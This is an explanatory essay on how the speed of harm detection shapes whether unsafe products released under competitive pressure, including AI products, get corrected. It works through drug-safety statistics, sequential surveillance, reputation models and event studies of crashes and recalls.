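# How quickly harm is detected, and whether unsafe products rushed out under competition get corrected

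## The steps from harm to correction

Firms cannot learn everything about a product before they sell it. A drug trial may follow a few thousand patients for a year or two, but some dangers appear only once millions of people take the drug at home, alongside other medicines, for longer than the trial lasted. Every industry therefore relies to some extent on correction after release. Somebody has to notice the injuries, trace them to the product, and make the firm repair it or take it off the market. How well this works depends a good deal on how quickly somebody notices the harm. News of an airliner crash spreads within an hour, while a modest rise in heart attacks among people who take a common painkiller can go unnoticed for years.

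The delay matters most where firms race to release first, because a race gives them a reason to take safety shortcuts. A safety shortcut is a test, safeguard or disclosure that a firm skips or weakens in order to release sooner or more cheaply than a rival. Many unsafe products involve no shortcut, since some dangers are unforeseeable. But firms choose whether to take shortcuts, so the prospect of punishment can deter them.

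### Why a race encourages shortcuts

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the usual economic account to AI companies, though little in the argument is specific to AI. Suppose several firms are working on the same kind of product, and finishing first is worth more than finishing second. Staff and money spent on testing can't be used to finish sooner. If one firm cuts its testing, it becomes more likely to win and the others less likely, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, each has roughly the same chance of winning as before, but their products are more dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which every firm would prefer that all of them took care, but each expects to lose by taking care alone.

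More competitors seem to make the problem worse. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled the race to build AI of roughly human ability. They found that each firm moves a larger share of its resources from safety to speed as more firms enter, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Some firms in the model keep racing even when they expect the prize to have negative value, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part.

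Some evidence also comes from real competition. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who compete to be first to publish the shape of a protein. The most promising proteins drew the most competitors, and scientists finished their structures faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which suggests that the race itself was responsible. A sloppy protein structure injures nobody directly, so this is evidence about haste rather than harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers more relevant but weaker evidence from a laboratory game. A player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour both affected how often the player chose the unsafe option. The paper presents these findings as exploratory because the researchers had not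 registered the analyses in advance.

Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition among the product makers generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may still spend too little, because other companies get part of the benefit. Askell and colleagues concede that being first is not always an advantage, because a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from the leader's customers. Whether a race produces shortcuts therefore depends on how much a firm would gain from speed and how much it would lose if its product hurt someone.

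### Three forces that restrain firms

Askell and colleagues group the possible losses under three forces: the market, liability law and regulation. In the market, customers avoid a product they know is dangerous or pay less for it, and the firm's reputation suffers, which investors also notice. For this to work, customers need accurate information about the danger, either before the release or from watching what happens afterwards.

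Liability law lets injured people sue for damages. It can also protect people who never bought the product and so can't put pressure on its maker by refusing to buy. Askell and colleagues give the example of a brake fault that led to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens. The fault could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as easily as the people inside the cars. Regulation can begin before anyone is injured. A regulator can require tests before a product is sold, and can later fine the maker or order a recall.

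If racing erodes safety, we would expect to see this in every industry where speed is profitable, including pharmaceuticals. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom. Their answer is that older industries have made firms bear more of the cost of their own failures, so the three forces and the industry's own rules raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. They call this the most plausible explanation but do not test it, and they allow that an unidentified factor may be at work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that AI developers face little of this pressure because few applications need approval, liability is unsettled, and customers struggle to judge safety for themselves.

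Even in the drug industry, testing before sale leaves some harms to be detected afterwards. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists medicines that companies or authorities took off the market between 1953 and 2013, and deaths were among the reasons in about a quarter of cases. A regulator who did not know which danger to test for has to wait for evidence, much as customers and courts do.

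### From harm to correction

For that evidence to have any effect, six things have to happen in order: harm occurs, somebody records it, somebody recognises that there is more of it than usual, somebody attributes it to the product, a person or body with power over the firm responds, and the product changes. The process can fail at any step. Suppose a firm wants to get its new bedroom heater into shops before the first cold week and ahead of a rival's, so it skips a six-week test of the coating on the heating element. When hot, the coating gives off a vapour that causes asthma attacks in some people.

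The attacks come within an hour or so. The time between exposure to a product and the injury it causes is called the latency, and here it is short. If the vapour had instead scarred people's lungs over twenty years, the chain would not have started until long after the heater had left the shops. Some users will only notice an acrid smell, open a window and feel fine. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A firm that records these reports as near misses, rather than filing them as complaints about smell, can learn of the fault before the first injury.

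Most people who have an attack use an inhaler and go back to bed, leaving no record. A few go to hospital, where a doctor writes down "asthma" without asking about the heating. Even in medicine, which has systems for reporting suspected drug reactions, doctors seldom report them. Onakpoya and colleagues cite lack of time, forgetfulness, conflicts of interest, unfamiliarity with the system and doubt about whether the drug caused the reaction as reasons.

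Even if the hospitals keep good records, they see asthma every winter, so nobody can tell from a single patient that anything has changed. The background rate is how often the same injury occurs in people who never used the product. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people without the heater have an attack in a given winter, compared with 26 in every 1,000 users. The relative risk, which is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users, is 26/20, or 1.3. To calculate it, an analyst needs to know the exposure, meaning how many people use the heater and how much, and the firm may be the only one with the sales figures. If 100,000 people sleep beside one, the heater causes 600 of their 2,600 attacks that winter, spread over every hospital in the country.

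Attribution means tracing a harm to a particular product, design choice or firm. A cold snap or a bad influenza season would also explain a rise in asthma, and if three manufacturers buy the same coating, it is unclear whose heater is at fault. Attribution is harder in court. Abelkop (2014) explains in *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument* that a person who sues over a toxic product must show both that it can cause her kind of illness and that it caused hers. Of the 2,600 heater users who had an asthma attack, 600 would not have had one without the heater, but none of the 2,600 can prove that she is one of those 600.

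Even solid evidence may bring no response, for example if the firm commissions its own study and the regulator waits for the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: officials who act early may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting leaves people exposed. A response may also change less than it appears to. The heater firm could alter the coating on next year's model and leave the old heaters in 100,000 bedrooms. Drug withdrawals are often partial too. Of the 462 medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country.

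### Measuring the delay

It helps to split the whole delay in two. Time to signal is the time from a product's release until the evidence of its harm is strong enough for a competent analyst to detect. Response lag is the time from that point until someone changes, restricts or withdraws the product. The sum of the two is the time to correction:

time to correction = time to signal + response lag

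The signal depends on the evidence that exists, even if nobody has looked at it. If the heater company's complaint files would have revealed the problem in January but nobody opened them until June, those five months count as response lag. Attribution falls partly before the signal and partly after it, because an analyst may have good grounds to suspect the heater well before a court has enough evidence to hold its maker liable.

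Drug withdrawals give a rough idea of how long these steps take. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of 8 years between a drug's launch and the first published report of the reaction, and a median of 6 years between that report and the first withdrawal anywhere. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 and 3 years. These intervals only approximate time to signal and response lag, because a first report is often one doctor's account of one patient, which is weaker evidence than a signal. The figures therefore probably make detection look faster and the response slower than they were, although case reports were the best evidence available in 71% of the withdrawals. The sample also includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it can't show how many harmful drugs are still on sale because one of the steps never happened.

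### Soon, concentrated, traceable

Bengio and colleagues write that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". These properties can occur separately, although people often treat them as one, perhaps because the familiar examples have all of them or none. An acute harm happens in a single visible event soon after exposure, such as a crash. A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that no single case proves it. Diffuse harms can still appear quickly, as with the heater's asthma attacks, which follow exposure within the hour.

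Slow harms can also be easy to trace. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically appears decades after a person breathes in asbestos. But it has few other causes, and Abelkop classes it among the harms that courts handle best, where the victim can readily identify both the injury and its source. Smoke from a tall factory chimney also has an obvious source, but it reaches a very large population, and no patient can tell whether it caused her bronchitis. When groundwater is polluted, the victims may be few and known, while there are many possible polluters.

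These properties interfere with correction at different steps. Long latency delays the first step. Diffuseness makes the extra cases hard to tell from ordinary ones, and poor traceability can protect a firm even after everyone agrees that the harm is real. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, notes that a firm may never face a suit if the harm it does is widely dispersed or hard to trace, and that it will take less care as a result. The delays can also add up. For a toxic chemical, Abelkop counts the time it takes to build up in the environment or the body, then the time until disease develops, until a doctor can detect it and until someone diagnoses it correctly. Abelkop then adds the years epidemiologists need to gather enough cases for a reliable study.

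### The hypothesis

Three well-documented cases lie at different points on this range. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for about five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack. Researchers still dispute how much social media harms adolescents. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has appealed a Los Angeles jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

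The hypothesis is that the longer the time to signal, the weaker and later the correction. Part of this is true by arithmetic, because time to correction is time to signal plus response lag. It remains to test whether slow signals are also followed by longer response lags or milder responses. Onakpoya and colleagues give some reason to doubt this for drugs, since they found that when reactions were reported sooner after launch, withdrawal did not follow the report any faster. Evidence against the hypothesis would include a harm that everyone could see at once but nobody corrected, or one that took decades to detect and then got a swift and thorough response.

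## Why some harms take years to detect

Suppose a company sells a new sleeping pill to older people, and it injures two of every 1,000 people who take it for a year. How soon anyone could detect this depends heavily on what the injury is. If the pill causes a form of blindness that almost nobody gets otherwise, a few eye doctors might expose it within months. If it instead makes the same number of people fall and break a hip, detecting the extra cases takes far more evidence, because hospitals already treat broken hips every day.

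### Rare injuries

For an injury like the blindness, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. Dividing 3 by the risk gives the number of people researchers must observe for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Onakpoya's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* gives the example of a drug that causes a serious reaction in 1 in 1,000 patients, so researchers would have to observe 3,000 patients.

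The 3 comes from calculating the chance of seeing no cases. Each patient has a 0.999 chance of not having the reaction, so the chance that none of the 3,000 has it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. With only 1,000 patients, researchers would have a 37% chance of missing the reaction.

The rule also works in reverse. If researchers observe n people and see no cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Typical trials have up to 1,000 patients, according to *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions* (Stricker and Psaty, 2004). A trial of 1,000 patients with no cases is compatible with a risk as high as 3 in 1,000, so the sleeping pill could pass it. Most trials also choose fairly healthy patients and exclude the elderly, who are the pill's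 main users in this example.

Far more people take a drug once it is on sale than during its trials. Stricker and Psaty calculate that a drug used by 1% of the British population in a given year is taken by 600,000 people. A reaction that strikes 1 user in 10,000 would injure about 60 of them. A trial of 1,000 patients would have had only a 10% chance of producing even one case.

### Common injuries

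The rule of three assumes that the injury never happens without the drug. That is nearly true of the blindness. Suppose its background rate is one case per million person-years. A person-year is one person using the product for one year, or two people using it for six months each. The pill adds 2 cases per 1,000 person-years, so the rule gives a 95% chance of at least one case in 3/0.002, or 1,500, person-years. Without the pill, the chance of a case over the same 1,500 person-years would be about 1 in 700, so even one case is suspicious.

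Even a distinctive harm can go undetected if nobody is looking for it. Thalidomide caused phocomelia, a rare malformation of babies' limbs that should have been easy to recognise. Stricker and Psaty write that identifying the cause still took several years because people were not yet familiar with drug safety problems.

Broken hips are different. Say 5 older people in every 1,000 break a hip each year without the pill and 7 in every 1,000 do so with it, a relative risk of 1.4. In 1,500 person-years of use we would expect 10 or 11 fractures instead of 7 or 8, and luck alone often produces a gap that size. To separate the pill from luck, researchers could run a trial with two groups, or "arms", and give the pill to only one of them. *Sample Size Rates* gives the formula for how large each arm must be:

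person-years per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ is the injury rate without the product and r₂ the rate with it. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers will tolerate a false alarm when the product is harmless. At the usual 5% level it is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the trial's power, which is the chance of detecting the harm if it is real. For 80% power it is 0.84. With the hip fracture rates, the calculation is:

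(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 + 0.007) / (0.007 − 0.005)² = 7.84 × 0.012 / 0.000004 = 23,520

So each arm needs roughly 23,500 person-years, and the whole trial about 47,000. We would expect about 165 fractures in the arm that takes the pill and 118 in the other. By chance, a count typically varies by about its square root, which is about 11 for 118, so a gap of 47 would stand out most of the time.

The table below keeps the harm at 2 extra cases per 1,000 person-years and changes only how common the injury already is.

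| Background rate | Rate among users | Relative risk | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | about 2 per 1,000 | about 2,000 | 1,500, with no comparison arm |
| 5 per 1,000 | 7 per 1,000 | 1.4 | 23,500 in each arm |
| 50 per 1,000 | 52 per 1,000 | 1.04 | 200,000 in each arm |

The size of the harm matters even more than the background rate, because the formula squares the difference between the two rates. If the pill added 1 fracture per 1,000 person-years instead of 2, each arm would need about 86,000 person-years, nearly four times as many.

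Drug safety experts choose their data with this in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and companies. The FDA describes this database as especially good for detecting events that are rare without the drug and useful for events soon after exposure, but less useful for events that are common without the drug. For heart disease and cancer, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends health-care databases instead, because they record patients whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Stricker and Psaty list several successful studies of this kind. The relative risks they give range from 2.5 to 7.1, well above that of the sleeping pill.

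An injury from a drug can also be hard to distinguish from the illness the drug treats. Stricker and Psaty give the example of a drug for irregular heartbeat that can also cause irregular heartbeat. A doctor who sees the patient getting worse will naturally blame the disease.

### Late injuries and missing reports

Counting in person-years assumes that every year of use is equally dangerous. If 12,000 people take a drug for a month, they add up to 1,000 person-years, as do 100 people who take it for ten years. But a study of the 12,000 could not reveal a cancer that takes eight years to develop unless it followed them long after they stopped taking the drug. *E-Synthesis* therefore treats a short study that finds no injuries as very weak evidence of safety. Its examples include antipsychotic drugs, which can cause a movement disorder after years of treatment, and DES, which caused cancer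 in daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* concludes that harms that develop only after long use cannot be discovered quickly. Recruiting more patients makes a rare injury easier to detect, but it doesn't make a slow disease appear sooner.

Under-reporting lengthens the delay further. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If doctors report only 6% of the blindness cases, an analyst who relies on reports needs 25,000 person-years of use, instead of 1,500, for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

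The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report the most severe drug reactions more reliably than milder ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of the 674 episodes that occurred over six years. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre reported about 72% of severe skin reactions.

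Uneven reporting can be as misleading as missing reports. If people always reported 6% of injuries, an analyst could estimate the total by multiplying the number of reports by about 17. But a news story can double the number of reports without any change in the number of injuries, and sudden, alarming injuries attract more reports than gradual ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that its figures probably under-count slow harms such as dependency for this reason.

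Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how an analyst can use incomplete reports to find groups at higher risk. Suppose people over 80 are 20% of the sleeping pill's users but account for 35% of the reports, which is 1.75 times their share. They may simply be more inclined to complain, but if we can assume that they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per injury as the average user, their risk of injury must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. When Dai and colleagues tried the method on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them. The weak point is the assumption about reporting, which can't be confirmed from the reports. The method also compares users with other users, so it would miss a harm that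 affected all of them equally.

Analysts often don't know the exposure either, meaning how much people have used the product. Fifty broken hips in 10,000 person-years of use matches the background rate, but fifty in 5,000 is double it, and a rise in reports may mean only that sales have risen. The FDA cautions that nobody can use its reports to estimate how often a reaction occurs, partly because many are duplicates or incomplete. Counts of AI incidents have the same limitation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends that analysts define the exposure as well as the harm before they compare two periods, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) argues that accurate monitoring depends on better reporting of exposure.

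### When there is nobody left to compare

Harm is also hard to detect when a product becomes so successful that almost everyone uses it. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* restates the classic argument that if everyone in a country had smoked the same number of cigarettes, a study of that country would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. It would find only whatever made some smokers more susceptible than others. Researchers could compare the country with one where few people smoke, but the countries might differ in other ways, or the people with cancer might not be the ones who smoked.

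When non-users are scarce, they usually also differ from users in ways that can distort the comparison. Even with unlimited data on people who take the sleeping pill, an analyst would need about 9,800 person-years of data on people who don't (7.84 × 0.005/0.002²). A large country could supply that even if 99% of older people took the pill. But the remaining 1% may be frailer than everyone else, or much fitter, and either difference could hide a relative risk of 1.4 or create the appearance of one.

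METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was studying productivity rather than harm when developers' reluctance to work without AI made the tools' effect harder to measure. In its first study, from early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI tools. In August 2025 METR began a second study, again randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, though lower pay may also have put some off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the result unreliable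 and thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

The tools had also changed between the two studies, since many developers had moved to AI agents that carry out whole tasks. Software studies are often hard to compare for this reason, because companies revise their products every few weeks or months. Suppose the sleeping pill's maker changed the recipe every six months and only one of four versions caused falls. If an analyst pooled two years of data and users were spread evenly over the versions, the average harm would be 0.5 extra fractures per 1,000 person-years instead of 2. By the formula above, each arm would need about 330,000 person-years, 14 times as many as before. Analysing each version separately avoids the dilution but leaves far less data on each. Even if the analyst finds the harm, the firm can reply that it no longer sells that version.

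Comparing injury rates before and after a product's release doesn't require a group of non-users, but the rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the product. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run of the US programme that monitors vaccines through electronic health records, in which the programme's developers compared an older whooping cough vaccine with its replacement. Earlier studies had led them to expect fewer seizures with the replacement, but the data appeared to show more. They traced this to a rise in recorded seizures over the years, most likely because the participating health organisations had become better at collecting data.

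### Checking the data as they arrive

An analyst who waits for the full 23,500 person-years will lose valuable time if the pill is more dangerous than expected. Testing the data every week could reveal the harm sooner, but each test is another chance for a false alarm about a harmless product. If the analyst applies the 5% level every time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 37% after a hundred (about two years of weekly checks), according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts the figure at 53% after a thousand tests, and a false alarm would be certain if testing continued forever.

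Sequential testing solves this by demanding stronger evidence at each check, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole programme stays at 5%. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe a version that US authorities use to monitor vaccines. At each check the analyst takes the number of injuries among users so far, c, and the number expected at the background rate, μ. If c is larger than μ, the analyst calculates:

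score = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The score rises as the background rate becomes a worse explanation of the injuries. Kulldorff and Silva calculate the exact threshold, which is 3.71 for a programme that runs until 100 injuries are expected and never signals on fewer than three. Suppose users of the sleeping pill have had 10 fractures when we would expect 5. The score is 1.93, so monitoring continues. An analyst who tested only once would have called this significant, because luck produces 10 or more cases only about 3% of the time. If the ratio stays the same until there are 20 fractures against an expected 10, the score reaches 3.86, which is above the threshold and triggers the alarm.

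Large effects reach the threshold quickly. In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, a product that quadruples the risk produces a signal, on average, by the time 1.5 background cases are expected. A product that doubles the risk takes about 9 expected cases, and one that raises it by 50% takes about 29. For hip fractures, which occur at a rate of 5 per 1,000 person-years, that is roughly 300, 1,800 and 5,700 person-years of use. A trial would need about 15,700 person-years in each arm to detect the 50% increase. The sequential method is faster partly because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and partly because it treats the background rate as known.

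Analysts have to estimate that rate from past records, and the estimate can be badly wrong. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested this approach on vaccines using "negative controls", conditions that the vaccines are not thought to cause. Depending on the analysis, the method wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of them. Recalibrating it brought false alarms down to the intended level, but it then missed more of the real harms. Records also change as hospitals add late entries and correct old ones. Sequential methods usually assume that data from earlier checks stay fixed, a problem that *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* addresses.

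*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) gives the best indication of how long detection takes. It applied sequential tests to old insurance records from nine US health plans, covering five well-established drug injuries and two control pairs of a drug and an injury with no known link. The tests detected four of the five injuries, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no false alarms on the controls. Those are respectable results for automatic monitoring, though two controls are too few to judge how often false alarms occur. The researchers also knew which injuries to look for. Somebody monitoring a new product has to watch for many possible injuries at once, and testing at the 5% level for 100 injuries that the product doesn't cause would produce five false alarms on average.

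False alarms also cause harm. During Israel's 2006 influenza vaccination campaign, four people died within 24 hours of their injections and the authorities interrupted the programme. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* reports that investigators later established that the deaths were coincidental, since all four people had been at high risk of sudden death. Using death rates for men in Beijing, the paper estimates that for every million people vaccinated, about one will have a sudden cardiac death within a day and seven within a week, even if the vaccine is harmless. Stopping a useful vaccine leaves people unprotected, and a regulator who does it too often will find it harder to persuade people the next time. But guarding against false alarms takes time too. Reducing the false-alarm rate in the hip fracture trial from 5% to 1% would raise the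 requirement from 23,500 to about 35,000 person-years in each arm.

### Delay while sales are growing

In a clinical trial, a short delay in detecting harm affects only the participants. Kulldorff and Silva point out that after release, the same delay affects everyone who uses the product, so finding a problem even a few weeks sooner can spare many people. The number spared depends on how fast the product is spreading.

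If use doubles every six months, taking two years to detect a harm instead of six months multiplies the total exposure by 15. Each half-year has twice the use of the one before, so the total after two years is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times the use in the first six months. If people take the sleeping pill for 100,000 person-years in its first six months, it injures 200 of them in that time and 3,000 by the end of two years.

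Rapid growth in use also brings in evidence faster. In the vaccine study of background rates, monitoring became sensitive enough by the first or second month for vaccines with rapid uptake, such as seasonal influenza, but as late as the ninth month for those with slower uptake. If the only obstacle is a shortage of person-years, rapid growth shortens the delay, but roughly the same amount of use occurs before the signal appears.

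This doesn't work when the delay comes from latency. Suppose the blindness appears eighteen months after a person takes the pill. At the end of two years, only the use from the first six months, one-fifteenth of the total, has had time to cause visible injuries. An analyst who divided the cases so far by all the use so far would underestimate the danger by a factor of 15. If the company withdrew the pill then, 14 out of every 15 people blinded by it would lose their sight after the withdrawal.

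## How delay weakens markets, courts and regulators

A firm that skips a safety test saves money now and risks a penalty later from customers, a court or a regulator. A penalty ten years away influences the firm's decision today less than one a month away.

### What customers can notice

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished between qualities that buyers can check before they pay, such as the style of a dress, and qualities they discover only through use, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna. Economists call products like the tuna experience goods. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. One of their examples was appendix removal. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she has to trust the surgeon.

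People who take a sleeping pill can judge its benefit for themselves but may be unable to detect its harm. A woman who takes one finds out on the first night whether it helps her sleep. But if it has raised her yearly risk of breaking a hip from 5 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000, she can't learn this from her own experience. Most likely she won't break a hip and will have nothing to complain about. If she does, there is a 5 in 7 chance that she would have broken it anyway. Customers will keep buying the pill and recommending it to friends until somebody compares many users with non-users and publishes the result.

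### How valuable a reputation has to be

When customers can learn about quality, the fear of losing them can keep a firm honest, provided it has enough to lose. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market in which no court enforces promises about quality, but customers tell each other about a bad product at once and never buy from its maker again. Firms in this market will still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, because they then lose no future profit when customers leave. To stay honest, a firm must be able to charge a premium over its costs, and the future premiums must be worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

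A simplified version shows the effect of delay. Suppose a shortcut saves a firm c a year, and its good reputation earns it a premium of p a year. Customers discover the shortcut after T years, and both the premium and the saving then disappear for good. The firm discounts future money at a rate r, which means that a dollar in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. An honest firm earns p a year forever, worth p/r today. A firm that takes the shortcut earns p + c a year for T years, worth (p + c) × (1 − e^(−rT))/r. Honesty pays only if p/r is at least as large as this, which simplifies to:

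p ≥ c × (e^(rT) − 1)

The table gives the yearly premium that would keep a firm honest if the shortcut saved it $1 million a year.

| Years until customers find out | Premium needed at r = 10% | Premium needed at r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $220,000 | $1.7 million |
| 5 | $650,000 | $11 million |
| 15 | $3.5 million | $1.8 billion |

At a 10% discount rate, a firm that expects customers to discover an unsafe product in two years needs a premium of only about a fifth of what it would save by cutting safety to make keeping the product safe worthwhile. If discovery takes fifteen years, the premium must be three and a half times the saving. At a 50% discount rate and the same fifteen-year delay, it must be about 1,800 times the saving, so concern for its reputation won't deter the firm.

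T covers the time to signal plus the time the news takes to reach customers and change what they buy. Klein and Leffler note that the premium has to be higher if customers communicate poorly or forget, or if new customers who haven't heard the news keep arriving. The simplified version also leaves out fines and damages, which would give the firm another reason to be honest.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same exponential relationship. He also considered qualities, such as safety features, that customers have only some chance of noticing in each period. The premium then has to equal the saving (c) times the discount rate (r), divided by the chance of discovery. With a discount rate of 10% and a one-in-ten chance each year, discovery takes ten years on average, and a premium equal to the saving is enough. If nobody could notice for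 exactly ten years, the premium would have to be 1.7 times the saving. A firm that might be exposed next month has more reason to take care than one that knows it is safe for a decade. By this reasoning, a long latency weakens the incentive to protect a reputation more than patchy reporting with the same average delay.

A race can push a firm's effective discount rate to around 50%. Suppose a firm discounts at 10% and believes it has a one-in-three chance each year of being driven out of business by a rival. Future profits matter only if the firm survives to earn them, which has the same effect as adding about 40 percentage points to r. Executives who think they must launch by spring or close will not worry much about the company's reputation in five years. The shortcut may also improve the firm's chance of survival, which makes it more tempting than the formula implies. Price competition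 can shrink the premium as well. However, a firm that expects to win the race and dominate its market for decades has a valuable future to protect, so a race may have the opposite effect on the leader.

Rapid growth makes cheating more tempting, because a firm can sell a great deal before customers find out. In Klein and Leffler's model, a high enough price premium can keep a firm honest, as long as cheating would not lead it to expand its sales too much. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the expansion can be up to 20 times what the firm would otherwise sell. By the same formula, the limit at 50% is only twice what it would otherwise sell.

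Legal standards can make reputation more effective at keeping firms honest. In Shapiro's model, raising the minimum quality that firms may sell reduces how much they can save by cheating, so a smaller price premium is enough to deter it. But a higher minimum also removes cheaper products that some customers would have preferred.

### Share prices after crashes and recalls

Economists use event studies to estimate how much firms lose when bad news breaks. They work out how a company's share price usually moves with the rest of the market, then measure how far the price departs from that pattern in the days around the news. If investors judge well, the fall reflects everything they expect the news to cost the company, including lost customers, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums.

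Plane crashes are a good test of how markets react when harm is detected almost immediately. *The Flight from Equity* (1987), an article in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*, describes an early version of a study that Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney published in 1989. They looked at 56 fatal crashes involving US airlines between 1964 and 1979. After the 31 crashes caused by pilot error, the airline's shares lost an average of 2.4% of their value, or $7.3 million per crash. Share prices did not react to the other 25. Mitchell and Maloney attributed about a third of the loss to higher insurance rates and the rest to lost business and goodwill.

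The same article reports a study by Andrew Chalk of 76 crashes between 1966 and 1981. Aircraft manufacturers lost an average of 3.8% of their market value, or about $21 million, in the 19 crashes where they were at fault. Don Chance and Stephen Ferris did not separate crashes by fault, and found losses for airlines but not for manufacturers. So it seems to matter a good deal who is blamed, even when everyone has heard about the harm. Official investigations usually take months, so investors were presumably judging fault from the early news.

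Losses of this size may not make an airline more careful. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, also found that airlines lost a statistically significant amount of share value after accidents, but the loss was quite small compared with the accident's total cost to society. They estimated how many passengers each airline would have carried without the accident, and found little or no drop in demand before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978 and only weak signs of one afterwards. Insurance covered most of the direct costs. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in share prices, but attributed them to investors using airline shares for short-term trading. They concluded that the losses give airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

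Studies of product recalls disagree even more. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman's 1985 study of 32 drug recalls between 1974 and 1982 found that shareholders lost about 12 times the direct cost of the recall. For cars, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018) reports that Jarrell and Peltzman found an average loss of 2.48% over 63 recalls. When George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected the data and removed overlapping recalls, 29 were left and the average loss fell to 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance. Stephan's paper, an undergraduate thesis, found no significant average effect across 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, each of at least 250,000 vehicles.

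That makes it hard to argue that investors reliably punish carmakers for defects, though it doesn't prove that recalls cost carmakers nothing. Recalls are so common that investors may already have allowed for the cost, in which case they learn little from the announcement. Jarrell and Peltzman also found that competitors' shares fell after a recall, although Hoffer and colleagues did not. If Jarrell and Peltzman are right, a careful firm can suffer for its rival's carelessness, which weakens the reward for being careful.

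Jovanovic (2021), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, uses a model of recalls to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value, so a firm that lost its entire reputation would keep more than nine-tenths of its value, before any fines or damages. Jovanovic proposes a tax on recalls, combined with a steady subsidy, to give firms the right incentive. But such a tax might also give firms a reason to delay recalls, as might a fall in the share price, because both penalties follow the recall rather than the defect.

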